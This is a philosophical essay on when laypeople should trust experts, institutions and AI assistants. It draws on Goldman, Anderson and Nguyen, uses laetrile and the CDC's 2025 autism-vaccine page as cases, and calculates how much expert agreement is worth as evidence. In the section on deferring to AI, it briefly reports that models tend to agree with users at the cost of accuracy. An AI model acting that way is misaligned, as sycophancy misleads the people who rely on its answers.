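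Understanding also protects people if an authority later turns out to be bad. Lackey warns that people who have relied only on an authority will have very little to go on if they come to reject it. She would prefer people to treat experts as advisers who explain their reasons and answer questions. She also suggests that laypeople who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can at least tell which one explains things better. This is risky advice, since a quack may explain things better than an oncologist.

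The man would therefore benefit from reading about how a trial separates a drug's effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway. He would see why his friend's stories are such weak evidence, and he could explain this to his sister. If he gets stuck on the statistics, that is not evidence against the trial.

### Deferring to an AI system

Asking an assistant gives the man another source to assess, and philosophers disagree about whether its answers are testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three reasons they don't count as testimony under standard theories: a machine doesn't intend to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold it responsible for a falsehood, and people can rely on it but not trust it in the full sense. Fricker, for instance, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", though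 she accepts that travellers can have good grounds for believing them. Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for statements that a system generates and delivers without another human directly involved, and that seem to the hearer like a human's.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that new definitions of this kind do little to settle when people should rely on AI. He suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers wherever they resemble humans in the relevant respects. This seems sensible as long as we also consider the differences. Hardwig's chain of reliance has to end with somebody who has the evidence, but a model's sentence about laetrile may be derived from the published trials or made up, and the wording can be the same in either case.

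Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority depends largely on what counts as an authority. Zagzebski already allows that a GPS can be authoritative for a driver. Rico Hauswald, as Bell reports, revises the definition so that AI systems can qualify alongside humans. Boisseau (2026) criticizes the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that the analogy is only meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, and does not require AI to be an expert. They add that the same system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If superior reliability is enough for authority, some systems will qualify on some subjects, and users will have to judge each subject separately.

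Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to preemption, which means setting aside one's own reasoning in favour of an authority's verdict, become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users who know of its excellent record may assume that it has already considered everything they know. AI systems can also shape what else people read, which makes a mistake harder to notice. And many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning in favour of a diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it. This last objection applies better to a program that classifies scans than to a chat assistant, which will give reasons when asked, although they may not be what produced the answer.

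Lange therefore proposes a total-evidence view. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user in none of the four situations accepts the output, so despite its name, this view is very close to Grundmann's narrower preemption. Lange thinks that few current systems would easily meet the standards for an artificial authority anyway. In his lecture *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) argues that AI advice requires a total-evidence view, regardless of which view is right for human experts, because only this secures meaningful human control. This argument is about who should be in charge, so it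 would apply even if complete deference gave people more true beliefs.

The arithmetic provides a better argument. The worked example assumed that the expert and the layperson judged independently, but people often tell an assistant what they think when they ask it a question. Models tend to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose an assistant repeats the user's opinion half the time and otherwise answers independently with 90% accuracy, while the user is right 60% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is only about 72%, compared with 93% for the independent expert. When they disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is still 86%, because they can disagree only when the assistant is answering independently. So if the man has said that he believes in laetrile, he should give more weight to an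 assistant's answer if it contradicts him than if it agrees. It would be better still for him to ask before giving his opinion.

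## How can a non-expert judge which experts deserve trust?

Suppose the man's friend now sends him to a doctor who runs a laetrile clinic, and the doctor tells him that the health agency has misread the trials. Both the doctor and the agency claim expertise, but the man knows no oncology, and it seems he would already need to know a good deal about cancer to tell which of them knows more. Plato raised the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

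The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) set out the modern form of the problem in *Experts*. A novice must judge between two experts who disagree, but has no opinions on the subject that he would be willing to use in judging them. Burge's default right to believe what people say doesn't help him, since he cannot believe both sides. But Goldman thinks Hardwig was too quick to call a layperson's reliance on experts blind, because a novice may have reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than the other's. Goldman suggests five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

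### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Novices mostly cannot judge experts' arguments directly. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them, and novices are also badly placed to judge how well the premises support the conclusion. But they can watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers and is never rebutted in return, that is some sign of superior knowledge, even to a listener who cannot judge the rebuttals. Quick and fluent answers are a much weaker sign, because practised debaters and coached witnesses give those too. Health agencies seldom debate clinic owners, however, and if a doctor makes forty claims in a video that nobody at the agency has watched, the lack of a reply isn't evidence either way.

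Credentials are easier to check, but Goldman points out that they rest on agreement, because examiners pass the trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that grants it, and an astrologer can hold a genuine diploma in astrology. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had many credentials but little demonstrated expertise.

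An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues that examined published research on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may not be due to bias, since companies probably pay to study the drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a favourable company-sponsored study is fairly weak evidence for a drug, while an unfavourable one deserves to be taken seriously.

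The friend's charge against the agency is about its interests. Agreement from health agencies in other countries would count against that charge, especially where the state pays for cancer treatment and would save a lot of money if a cheap substance worked. The clinic doctor earns his living from laetrile. Looking at interests fails when people hide their funding. It also fails when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because its members habitually exaggerate their results to win grants. Goldman thinks novices will have a hard time detecting a shared bias.

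Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best source of evidence for a novice. Novices can check past answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people alive today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone standing in the street there will know. An expert who keeps getting such things right must have some method that other people lack, and so must a mechanic whose repairs work. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, a novice has some reason to trust the people they train and the colleagues they recommend.

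Track records are also easy to fake. A swindler can write to 3,200 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall, and then write again only to those who received the correct forecast. After five rounds, 100 people have seen him get five forecasts right in a row. A clinic can create a similar impression without meaning to deceive, because patients who die don't give testimonials. Goldman specifies that the treated system must recover faster than untreated ones. For cancer, that comparison takes a clinical trial, so the man cannot judge the clinic's record from its thank-you letters.

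### Anderson's checklist

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens can judge scientists well enough for a democracy to base its policies on science, and she gives criteria for judging them.

She ranks people's expertise by their distance from the research. Laypeople rank lowest, followed by people with science degrees in remote subjects and then scientists with doctorates in other fields. Scientists trained in the field rank higher, and those who regularly publish in it rank higher still. Those whose work their colleagues build on and those who lead the field rank highest. She thinks the weight a listener gives to testimony should rise especially steeply over the last three steps.

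The warning signs of dishonesty are conflicts of interest, past fraud or plagiarism, cherry-picked data, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Anderson's third criterion is responsiveness to criticism, which she calls epistemic responsibility. People fail it by refusing without good reason to share data, by taking their claims to the press before showing them to other experts, or by repeating a claim after somebody has refuted it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still see that he hasn't answered.

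Anderson tests her criteria on global warming. She imagines a citizen with a high-school education and basic search skills, who uses only the first few results of a simple web search and the prominent links in them. Starting from Wikipedia, she quickly finds a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also finds the Oregon Petition against the consensus, with 31,072 claimed signatures. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 of the signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher among them.

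The signs on any such checklist can be faked. The petition's organisers circulated it with a report laid out to look like an article from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a made-up volume number. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent 304 open-access journals versions of a bogus paper about a cancer drug, with errors that a competent reviewer should have caught. More than half accepted it. Someone who only checks whether a laetrile study appeared in a "peer-reviewed journal" can therefore go badly wrong. Responsiveness can also be faked. Anderson grants that if the man who rejected evolution had replied that two of the fossil animals were reptiles, his answer would have had the form of a rational response, despite being false. A fraud who invents a new reply each time will pass her test until someone who knows the subject examines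 the replies.

Global warming was also an easy case, because thousands of people had already argued about it in public and volunteers had sorted out the results. Anderson concedes that people who can apply the criteria may not do so. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a serious risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an equally well-credentialed author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed. Participants were judging the experts by their conclusions, even though the credentials were supposed to prevent this.

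### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* raises the deeper worry that in some fields an outsider has nothing to check. Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results that an ordinary adult can assess. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and because planes rarely crash, anyone has reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give each other. Other fields are subtle, such as number theory, where a good proof looks much like gibberish to an outsider.

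Non-experts who can't test a field directly may still be able to judge it by its links to a field they can test. Nguyen trusts particle physicists because nuclear engineers rely on them, and the reactors and bombs work. He calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts can't test it directly or through such links. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and suggests that high finance was close to being one before the mortgage crash. On an island, people who already have fairly good judgement can find advisers who improve it, but novices can't, and people with bad judgement tend to choose advisers who make it worse.

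The proper test of cancer medicine is the clinical trial, which a non-expert cannot easily interpret. But cancer medicine is linked to other areas of medicine whose results are plain to everyone, such as anaesthetics that keep people unconscious through surgery. These results give a non-expert some reason to trust medical training and licensing in general. They give less reason to trust, say, a health agency's dietary guideline, because nothing so visible would happen if the guideline were wrong.

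### When agreement is evidence

Most people who cannot judge the experts will count them. The value of that count depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose ten experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, both answers start out equally likely, and all ten experts give the same answer. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, while each copied opinion leaves the odds unchanged.

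| How the ten came to agree | Odds that they are right |
|---|---|
| All ten judged independently | about 4,800 to 1 |
| Three judged independently and the rest copied them | about 12.7 to 1 |
| One judged and nine copied | 7 to 3 |

An outsider usually does not know which row applies, and even a small chance of copying greatly lowers the odds that unanimous experts are right. If there is a 1% chance that nine of the experts copied the first, and otherwise all ten were independent, the odds fall from 4,800 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Ten independent experts of such modest ability would agree on the right answer only about 3% of the time, so unanimity is a sign that something else produced the agreement. With experts who are each 95% reliable, unanimity is normal, and the same 1% chance of copying leaves the odds at about 1,200 to 1.

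Goldman makes the underlying point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim, H. Once a listener has taken X's opinion into account, Y's opinion should multiply the odds on H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for someone who follows X only 80% of the time, provided he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would sometimes have noticed that X was mistaken, for example by running a separate experiment or by checking X's reasoning for faults.

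A minority can therefore have the better case. If seven of the ten experts say yes, but six of them copied the seventh, and the other three independently say no, the odds are about 5.4 to 1 that the three are right. Goldman's own example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. He is more willing to go with the majority when nearly all the experts agree, but he thinks a novice will often have no good basis for doing so when the split is closer.

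In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) rejects the principle behind the guru example, that dependent opinions add nothing. Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who criticised Hume) argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the cases of gurus and rumours do not make the principle plausible. He ends with a qualified defence of judging by how many experts are on each side.

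One reason to side with him is that followers usually choose whom to follow. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out Lackey's version of this thought using a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad checked her working first, his agreement is clearly some evidence that the answer is right. Even if he checked only that she was good at logic, an onlooker who was unsure about Beth learns that someone else thinks well of her. Goldman's formula can accommodate this. Suppose a reviewer endorses 95% of a colleague's correct answers and 60% of the mistaken ones. The reviewing is sloppy, but the ratio of the two rates is still about 1.6, so an endorsement raises the odds that an answer is correct from 7 to 3 to about 3.7 to 1. Much of the dispute then depends on how often real followers are blind.

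Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Once the first few agree, it can be sensible for newcomers to go along with them, whatever their own evidence suggests. From then on, an observer learns nothing new from the newcomers' choices.

Opinions can also be redundant when nobody has copied anybody. Barnett imagines that Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions are all using the same method. Under Barnett's rule, an opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from opinions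 already taken into account. People who rely on a common source are not always so predictable. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of this debate, describes two specialists who separately accept a claim after reading the same new book. Their two endorsements are worth more than one, because each specialist knew enough to have been able to reject the claim.

### Miller's conditions for a consensus

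Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks that Goldman looks for independence in the wrong place. Scientists divide up the work and rely on each other's results, which makes their opinions dependent, yet a large group working this way often does better than isolated individuals would. Argument between colleagues also makes their opinions more dependent and usually better. But people who have never met may have used the same method, and then their agreement counts for no more than one opinion. Miller asks instead whether shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He thinks it is when three conditions are all met, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

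First, the parties must agree about the same thing, using the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which all the delegates could sign partly because it left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings. Second, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, and the group must not ignore or suppress evidence against it. Third, the group must be socially diverse, so that no shared interest or background explains the agreement. Miller asks the reader to imagine a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemistry. If tobacco companies turned out to have funded all of the research, the variety of evidence would no longer be reassuring.

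The third condition is the most open to dispute. Critics can object that science produced good theories for centuries while it excluded most of humanity. Miller answers that those consensuses may have been less secure than they seemed, because nobody was there to propose the alternatives. This is plausible for theories about human beings, but less so for the chemistry of 1900, which would probably not have looked very different. Miller gives examples from plant genetics and mathematics, however.

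The history of stomach ulcer research shows how hard the conditions are to apply from outside. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. These separate pressures all favored the acid theory, and the defenders of the bacterial theory had low status. In 1984 one of them, Barry Marshall, infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. A patient in 1975 who followed Anderson's ranking would have sided with the leaders of the field and been wrong, but the choice would still have been reasonable because most people who challenge a medical consensus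 are wrong.

### The dispute over transparency

All of these tests need information, and experts can help by disclosing more of it. Anderson counts a refusal to share data against a scientist, and she gives an example of openness working well. Critics attacked a published reconstruction of northern temperatures over the past thousand years. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance of the result, and one of the original researchers published a corrected version with better data. A layperson can follow these events without understanding the statistics.

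In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill also objects to publishing everything because people who know their words will become public have a reason to make them bland or evasive. An employer who expects the candidate to read a reference, for example, will leave out the useful part. Nguyen develops this objection in a later paper, *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often have reasons that outsiders cannot follow, so if they have to justify everything to the public, they can either invent reasons the public will accept, which is dishonest, or do only what they can easily explain, which wastes their skill. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption but argues that it also causes these problems.

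In a 2018 paper on the ethics of science communication, the philosopher Stephen John argues that many people wrongly believe that good scientists never take sides, never make awkward choices about data and never complain about their critics. When these people see how scientists actually work, he says, they lose trust that was warranted. His main example is the emails that hackers took from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and released in 2009.

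John may well be right about how people reacted, but concealment is a risky response. The emails came out anyway, and they looked worse because they had been private. Concealment also undermines consensus as evidence. Miller recounts how leading geneticists drafting a 1956 National Academy of Sciences report on the dangers of atomic radiation hid their serious disagreement about what doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they believed that the public could not cope with uncertainty. Anyone who took the report's unanimity as evidence was misled, and once people know that experts hide disagreement, they have less reason to believe the next unanimous report.

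O'Neill's and Nguyen's objections apply mainly to making experts work and deliberate in public, and much less to publishing their funding, their data and the fact that they disagree. The geneticists could have met in private and still reported that they did not agree. The independent review that O'Neill favours may be enough to check experts' detailed reasoning, as it was with the temperature reconstruction.

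### What an assistant could add

An assistant with web access could do much of the searching that Anderson asks of citizens and look well beyond the first few results. This would help people apply each of Goldman's tests, though each also depends on things that no search will find.

| Evidence | What an assistant could do | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Find the main objections to a claim and check whether its author has answered them | Why someone has not replied |
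| Agreement | Trace citations back to the original studies and count those | Private pressure on dissenters, or assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Credentials | Check a degree, a publication record and the standing of a journal | Skill or incompetence that left no public trace |
| Interests | Look through funding statements, patents and company records | Payments that nobody disclosed |
| Track record | Collect dated predictions, including the failed ones | Failures that nobody recorded |

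Tracing citations may be the most useful of these, since few people have the patience for it. Suppose ten medical websites say that laetrile does not work and eight of them cite the same trial. The man then has one trial and eight endorsements of it, which is stronger evidence than one website but much weaker than eight trials. The assistant should also trace the other side's sources, and tell him if forty pages of testimonials all come from one book. If it traced only the claims it already doubted, it would make its own opinion look better supported than it is.

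The search will get harder as AI writes more of what people find. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates part or all of about 9% of US news articles. Ten articles that rephrase one press release may share no wording and cite nothing, so readers can easily mistake them for ten independent reports. The paper calls for technical systems that record where information came from. These records would help readers spot a shared source, but they wouldn't show that the source was reliable.

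An assistant's own opinion has the same weakness, because it comes partly from training on text in which a claim that a thousand people copied may appear as often as one that a thousand people checked. The man also gains little by asking three assistants if their developers trained them on largely the same text. By Barnett's rule, the second and third answers count only to the extent that he could not have predicted them from the first. He would learn more by asking one assistant which trials its answer rests on and who paid for them, and then looking up the reports to check that they exist.

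## When is it reasonable to distrust an expert institution?

Goldman's and Anderson's tests are for people choosing between experts, but many people who doubt a health agency face a different question. They remember something the agency did, or dislike what it seems to care about, and wonder whether that is reason enough to stop listening. Often it is a reason to doubt some of what the agency says, and the hard part is deciding how much. Someone who catches an agency misleading the public about masks has reason to doubt its advice on masks, and perhaps its advice in other emergencies, but very little reason to doubt its tables of drug doses. It helps to ask what caused the failure and which other claims the same cause would affect.

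### Past wrongs against a group

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. By 1969 the study had passed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, which reviewed it that year and chose to continue. The study stopped only after Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the service, took the story to the press.

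The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that news of the Tuskegee study led Black men living closer to Tuskegee to see doctors less and die sooner, reducing their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. The estimate relies on comparing places at different distances from Tuskegee, so anything else that changed in the same pattern could distort it. In a 2006 survey by Ralph Katz and colleagues, Black adults were more afraid than white adults of taking part in medical research, but just as willing to do it.

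The philosopher Naomi Scheman argues in a 2001 essay on objectivity that people can rationally distrust even correctly done science. In her view, calling a result objective means claiming that everyone has good reason to rely on it. Outsiders cannot inspect the methods, so their reason has to come from how the institutions around the science behave, and a group that those institutions have mistreated may not have one. Heidi Grasswick adds that this distrust harms the mistreated group further, because its members lose the use of sound knowledge. Both hold that the institution is mainly responsible for repairing the trust.

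The Tuskegee doctors knew that penicillin worked, but they were dishonest with their patients. The study is poor evidence that medicine doesn't work, and much better evidence that officials may deceive Black patients when they have something to gain. It therefore gives Black patients the most reason to distrust an invitation to join a trial, and the least reason to distrust advice that officials give to everyone and follow themselves. A Black parent who learns that white doctors give their own children the same vaccine has some reason to think that this motive for deception is absent.

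Other failures do concern competence. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported that pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. This is a reason to distrust only that device, but it is important for a Black patient who is struggling to breathe.

### Errors and messages that were less than candid

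On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" at keeping ordinary people from catching the coronavirus, and that health workers needed them. In March the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out that it was hard to see why masks would protect doctors and nobody else. On 3 April the CDC advised the public to wear cloth face coverings.

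The reversal has two possible explanations, which justify different amounts of distrust. Officials may have changed their minds as they learned that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. In that case, the reversal shows only that early advice about a new disease is unreliable, and an agency that never reversed itself would be worse. But officials also wanted to save scarce masks for hospitals, as Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, acknowledged that June. If this influenced what they said about how well masks work, the distrust should extend to any subject on which the truth might lead the public to do something officials don't want.

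Fauci gave a clearer example in December 2020, when he told *The New York Times* that he had raised his public estimate of the share of people who needed immunity partly because polls showed that more Americans would accept a vaccine. The change was small and within the range he thought plausible, but listeners who took the number as a report of the science were getting an estimate that polls had also shaped.

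The replication crisis is a different sort of failure, because most of the researchers were sincere. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. This is a good reason to doubt a surprising result from one small study, but hardly any reason to doubt a result that many groups have repeated. People who cite the crisis against vaccines should therefore doubt the vaccine scare instead. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, described 12 children, and later studies failed to find the link.

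### Value judgements inside the advice

Irzik and Kurtulmus point out that a person can accept an agency's honesty and skill and still object to how much evidence it required. Their point belongs to an older argument that Richard Rudner made in 1953 about what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence.

If approving a bad drug is *k* times as bad as withholding a good one, a regulator should approve a drug only when the probability that it is good exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 90% if *k* is 9 and 50% if *k* is 1. When the evidence supports a probability of 80%, a regulator who sets *k* at 9 will refuse the drug and a patient who sets it at 1 will want it, even though neither has misread the evidence.

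Laetrile led to a dispute of this kind in the 1970s, when terminally ill patients sued for access to it. An appeals court accepted that "safe" and "effective" meant little for people who were dying, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1979 because Congress had made no exception for them. The patients had a fair point about *k*, which somebody with weeks to live can reasonably set very low. But a low *k* would not have helped them much, because when Charles Moertel and colleagues gave laetrile to 178 cancer patients, they found no substantive benefit, and several patients had close to lethal levels of cyanide in their blood.

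Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide. That would work in the example above. But agencies mostly publish flat statements, and researchers make many choices before there is a probability to report. In Heather Douglas's example, a pathologist has to classify a slide of rat liver that may or may not show a tumour. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes the chemical being tested look more dangerous than leaving them out would.

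In *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that some parents hesitate because they distrust institutions and have different values from health officials. She argues that many of them want to know what is best for their own child, while officials have only worked out what is best for the population. Officials usually think these parents misunderstand the science, but more statistics about the population will not persuade them, and may confirm their suspicion that nobody is listening.

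Her account probably fits parents who want to delay a vaccine better than those who think vaccines cause autism, because the belief about autism is a factual one. However, the two groups overlap. KFF, a health research organisation, reported in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) that 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines cause autism, but most people were unsure rather than convinced.

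A disagreement about values gives a person reason to question a recommendation, but usually not the findings behind it. The exception is a finding that met only a low standard of evidence. Stephen John has proposed that scientists addressing the public should assert only what meets a high, fixed standard, so that people with very different values can all rely on it. However, scientists would then have to stay quiet, or hedge heavily, when an early warning would save lives.

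### Capture

An institution is captured when an outside interest controls what it concludes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995 with a label stating that its slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. No clinical study had shown this. Curtis Wright, who led the medical review, later took a job at Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer. His later job is a good reason to re-examine the approval, though it does not prove that he favoured the company.

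Commercial capture is a reason to distrust an institution only on matters that affect the company's financial interests. It would give the man with the sick sister reason to doubt what the agency publishes about the company's drug and the drug's rivals, but not its warning about contaminated lettuce. The direction of the bias also matters, as it does in Goldman's example of company-sponsored drug studies. If a company has captured its regulator, the regulator's approvals of that company's drugs are less credible, but its warnings about them are somewhat more credible.

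Political capture can spread faster because it works through appointments. It is also hard for outsiders to notice, because the agency's name, logo and web address stay the same. An agency earned its track record through particular staff and procedures. Once somebody overrides them, the record is much weaker evidence that the agency's next statement is reliable.

### Echo chambers and polluted environments

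All of these grounds are open to abuse, since anybody can accuse any institution of corruption. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), Nguyen distinguishes two ways of being cut off from good information. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps because of their friends or the news they follow, and hearing it may be all they need. Members of an echo chamber do hear the other side, but their leader has taught them that outsiders are malicious or dishonest. When outsiders attack the leader, as he predicted, his followers trust him more.

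To calculate how strong this protection is, suppose a laetrile supporter hears a doctor deny that laetrile works. He thinks corrupt doctors always deny it, while honest doctors deny it 95% of the time if laetrile doesn't work and 5% of the time if it does.

| His estimate that the doctor is corrupt | How much the denial multiplies the odds that laetrile doesn't work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.955 ÷ 0.145, or about 6.6 |
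| 90% | 0.995 ÷ 0.905, or about 1.1 |

A supporter who is 90% sure of corruption learns almost nothing from the denial, and his arithmetic is correct. More doctors don't help if he thinks they are either all in the plot or all honest. A unanimous denial from ten of them would then multiply the odds by only 1.07.

Nguyen thinks that members of an echo chamber may reason carefully from the beliefs they already hold, so presenting them with facts achieves little. To escape, they would have to suspend their trust in everyone and rebuild it from scratch. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a family of leading white nationalists and began to leave the movement after receiving dinner invitations from a Jewish fellow student.

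Neil Levy goes further in defending such people. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that nearly everyone forms beliefs about science by deferring to sources that seem competent and well-meaning, and that this is rational. But other people, he says, have polluted the information environment with sham journals, hired experts and petitions like the Oregon one, so the usual signs of expertise no longer lead to the truth. On this view, Kahan's participants, who rated experts by their conclusions, were not necessarily foolish, because a person who is confident that a claim is false has some reason to think less of anyone who asserts it. Levy therefore wants to clean up the information environment rather than teach people to reason better.

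Levy is probably right about blame, but distrust can be blameless and still misplaced. A follower who reasons faultlessly from what a fraud told him still refuses the treatment that would have saved his life. Levy's defence would also cover someone who trusts the fraud, so it cannot separate good grounds for distrust from bad ones. A better test reverses the one for warranted trust. Reasonable distrust depends on something the institution did and might not have done, and it weakens if the institution puts that right. If a person would distrust the institution whatever it did, their distrust is not evidence about it.

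### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC stated at the top of its web page *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The header below read "Vaccines do not cause autism". The agency cited a 2012 review of eight vaccines by the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies. It also cited its own 2013 study of how many antigens (the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response) children had received, and nine studies since 2003 that found no link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.

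On 19 November the CDC replaced the text of *Autism and Vaccines*. The new version's first key point is that the statement in the old header is "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has yet to exclude infant vaccines as a cause of autism. The second is that "studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities." The old header stayed, with an asterisk leading to a note that the agency had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) after Kennedy promised to leave such statements up.

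Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change to the CDC's messaging on autism and vaccines himself, according to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC's Baseless New Guidance on Autism*. Nobody consulted the CDC's own group on developmental disability. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the agency's chief medical officer in August, said that CDC scientists had played no part, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

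HHS, the CDC's parent department, justified the change under the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. It held that the old claim went beyond the evidence. According to the new text, officials had made the claim "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". People had similarly accused officials of shading the truth in the mask advice to influence behaviour. A department spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the change a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". When KFF Health News asked him for evidence that anyone had suppressed studies, he pointed to older reports, some of which had called for more research. He did not reply when asked for one study that showed a link.

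### What the studies show

The department's argument is partly true. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and a federal review in 2021 found nothing new. The old page flatly denied that any vaccine causes autism, when a careful agency might have acknowledged that researchers have not tested every vaccine separately.

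But a shortage of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism, and researchers have tested the ways people thought vaccines might cause it. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* recounts how suspicion moved from MMR to thimerosal, and then to aluminium and the number of vaccines. Each time, studies found no link. Susan Kressly, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people in seven countries.

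Several scientists replied to the CDC that nobody can prove a negative. More exactly, studies can limit how large an effect could be, but they can't reduce that limit to zero. Anders Hviid's 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children estimated that those who had the MMR vaccine were 0.93 times as likely as the others to receive an autism diagnosis, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. An increase of more than about 2% would fit those data poorly. The CDC now objects that such studies are observational. That is true, but a randomised trial would require doctors to leave some children without protection against measles.

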